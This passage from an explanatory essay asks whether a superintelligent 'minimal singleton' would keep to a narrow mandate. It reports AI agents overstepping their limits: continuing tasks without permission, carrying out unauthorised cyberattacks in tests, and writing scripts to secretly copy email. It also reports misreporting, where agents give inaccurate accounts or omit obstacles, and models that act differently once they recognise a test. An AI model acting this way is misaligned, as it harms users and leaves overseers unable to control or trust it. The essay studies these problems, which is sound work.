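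This is a good reply to the worries about crises and unclear boundaries, where the mandate would grow only if the AI overstepped. It is a weaker reply to the worry about legislatures. An AI that cared most about doing what elected governments asked would accept every power they offered, so its mandate would grow because it obeyed.

Whether the mandate stayed limited would also depend a lot on how the AI's makers worded it. An AI told to minimize the risk of extinction would have a reason to control anything that affected that risk, and it would discover more such things as it learned. An AI told to enforce a ban on a list of weapons would not have that reason, but people would have to update the list whenever someone invented a new weapon, and each update could expand the mandate too far.

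A separate system could enforce a limit by checking that each action is within the mandate, an option Neyman mentions in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. This would partly answer Rost's point about overseers, because the checker could be as capable as the system it checked. Rost also thinks a workable proposal would probably need several systems that check one another. But humans would have to trust the checker for the same reasons they had to trust the ruler, and a checker built from the same model might share its mistakes.

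A commenter on Neyman's post suggested limiting what the regime remembers. Police who search a house for a virus can't forget what else they see, but an AI inspector could report only on the forbidden weapon and then have its memory wiped. This might justify broader searches than people would accept from human police. Another reader replied that people shouldn't by default trust the claim to be searching only for weapons, and that even if it were true at first, the searches would set a precedent that others could use for different purposes. He thought a sufficiently transparent system might reduce the problem.

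Another proposal is to have several watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the one that suited them. The risk of losing residents would give each watchman a reason not to overreach. But if one territory were lax about a weapon that could kill billions, people everywhere would be in danger.

Rules about changing the mandate, such as one that makes new powers expire, might be more useful. Suppose a regime gains a new power once every twenty years on average. If it never loses any, it will have about five extra powers after a century and fifty after a thousand years. If each new power expires after ten years, the regime will hold only half an extra power on average (1/20 × 10).

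This works only if legislatures let powers expire. If they renewed each one nine times out of ten, it would last an average of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 years, and the regime would eventually hold about five extra powers. If they renewed each one 99 times out of 100, the average would be 1,000 years and the regime would eventually hold about fifty. Rost's condition that people must regularly reauthorise the AI's role has the same weakness. Voters who feared that ending the role would let someone release a deadly virus would probably renew it every time.

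Neyman's consensus rule for changing the watchman's duties would slow the transfer of new powers, but it would also make it hard to take back a power that turned out to be a mistake. A constitution could instead require a consensus to widen the mandate and only a majority to narrow it.

### A humble superintelligence

In the blog post *Humble Superintelligence* (January 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes building restraint into the AI's character by making it humble, cautious and multilateral. He compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than any of the students but still allows that one of them might be right on some point. The AI could stay humble by imagining another superintelligence that disagreed with it.

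Caution would mean taking a small step, seeing how others react and then reassessing. Schwitzgebel argues for it because anyone who simply does what they think best is deciding for the whole world. If one person can bring about an outcome alone, someone may do so even when 99 per cent of people think it would be bad. A multilateral AI would therefore seek support from humans, and from AI systems with different designs or goals, before doing anything disruptive, and it would not manipulate people to get that support.

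These traits would make an AI less likely to exceed its mandate in a crisis or to decide a doubtful boundary in its own favour. But they are harder to combine with a minimal singleton's job, which may require stopping an attack within hours and over the attackers' objections. The AI would have to be decisive inside its mandate and hesitant outside it, so it would again need to know where the boundary was. Multilateralism also wouldn't prevent legislatures from handing over too much control, since they would all have agreed to it.

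Schwitzgebel also imagines a superintelligence influenced by Daoism that would view people much as a nature lover views wild animals, valuing their lives without interfering. The commenter Jared Harris thought this could lead the AI to preserve what it found beautiful even when people objected, or to manage them invisibly. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. The same worry applies to Bostrom's idea of a singleton that people hardly notice, since it might start doing more without their realizing.

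### Unused power as domination

Some philosophers would object to a minimal singleton even if its mandate never grew. In the republican tradition, as Philip Pettit has developed it, people are unfree if someone else dominates them. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the agent to take account of what those affected think is in their interests. A singleton that held enormous power but never used it could therefore still dominate everyone.

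The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that a superintelligent AI that consulted people and did what they wanted would still not leave them free unless they could stop it when they disagreed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets, because they can run around the house only as long as the owner allows it. He thinks the ultimate check on governments is that citizens can overthrow them.

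Sparrow considers an AI that is certain never to want to harm people. He argues that people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he worries that an AI with fixed motives might be stuck with a mistaken idea of what people want. He concludes that we should reconsider doing AI research at all if we really expect it to lead to superintelligence.

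Domination, in Pettit's sense, is a strong objection to calling life under a minimal singleton free, but it is not a reason to expect the singleton's mandate to grow. People would be dominated even if the singleton never went beyond its list of bans. The objection also does not help much in choosing between a narrow regime and a total one, because both could have the same capacity to interfere. Someone who also cares about actual interference would still have good reason to prefer the narrow one.

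The objection does bear on stability indirectly. If people can't contest the singleton's decisions, they can't reverse an expansion of its mandate once it has happened. Sparrow also expects people to pander to a superintelligence that has this much power over them, much as cats and dogs please their owners. Legislators who wanted its goodwill might offer it more authority or avoid questioning how it used the authority it had.

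Sparrow's objection would be weaker against a singleton whose decisions came from elections, but it would still apply, because voters would depend on the AI agents that enforced the results.

### Whether current AI systems stay within their scope

AI developers already have trouble keeping their systems to what users have authorised. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. It was also less likely than before to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls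 the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Tests of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, gave conflicting results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Astra never did, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite pattern in simulated cyberattacks. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

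Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway, because it thought the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. These tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the institute noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it realised the environment was simulated. Still, a model that looks perfect on one test of staying within scope can do badly on another.

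Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured overstepping more broadly. They developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an AI agent had gone beyond its instructions. One task was to find a programming error without posting on a forum in the user's name. They ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of software. The agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs.

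Agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 per cent) as at low effort (19.3 per cent), and agents that finished more tasks did not overstep less. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the others. This fits Schwitzgebel's hope for an AI that asks first, though it doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate.

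A detailed mandate might prevent a lot of overreach. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of programming agents on harmless tasks, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, never overstepped when its instructions spelled out what it could do. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of the same scenarios, which supports Rost's concern about unclear boundaries. But in the British tests, Astra sometimes carried on with attacks even after being told that anything not listed was out of scope.

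OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A commentary on OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying the model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. The model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

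The next day OpenAI disclosed a stranger case, described in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI thought the cause might be training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but wasn't sure.

All of this proves very little about superintelligence. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study worked for at most five minutes on tasks based on known failures, so 19.2 per cent is not the rate at which agents overstep in ordinary use. Overstepping on one task also differs from accumulating powers over decades, and no government was offering these agents more authority. A superintelligence's makers might train it far better, or its greater abilities might make its failures harder to detect.

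The evidence weakens the hope that more capable systems will respect limits simply because they understand them better. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 because it controlled the model, but nobody could do that to a singleton.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could study human institutions more systematically than Rost does by taking a large sample that began with narrow mandates, including ones that no longer exist, and recording how often their powers grew, by which route, and whether expiry dates or strict amendment rules slowed the growth. If most mandates stayed narrow when outsiders could enforce them and grew when outsiders couldn't, this would support Rost's explanation. If they grew at about the same rate either way, human ambition might be the main cause, and Bostrom's point about AI would matter more.

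Researchers could run long simulations in which an AI system has a narrow job and simulated legislatures keep offering it more power. The simulations could include crises in which overstepping would save lives and cases that the system's instructions don't clearly cover. The most useful result would be how often the system refused powers that everyone wanted it to have, since current tests mostly measure whether systems take powers they weren't offered.

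Researchers could test Rost's claim that checks fail together by giving the same AI system a series of less and less capable supervisors. They would record how well each one spotted false explanations, noticed breaches of the mandate and knew when to shut the system down. If all three abilities collapsed at about the same level of supervisor capability, Rost would probably be right. If supervisors too weak to spot false explanations could still notice breaches, a limit on scope would be easier to enforce than he fears.

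These experiments would be inconclusive if the system recognised them as tests. It would be more convincing to give AI systems real but limited authority that people could revoke, such as monitoring compliance with one treaty, and see whether anyone revoked it when the system overstepped.
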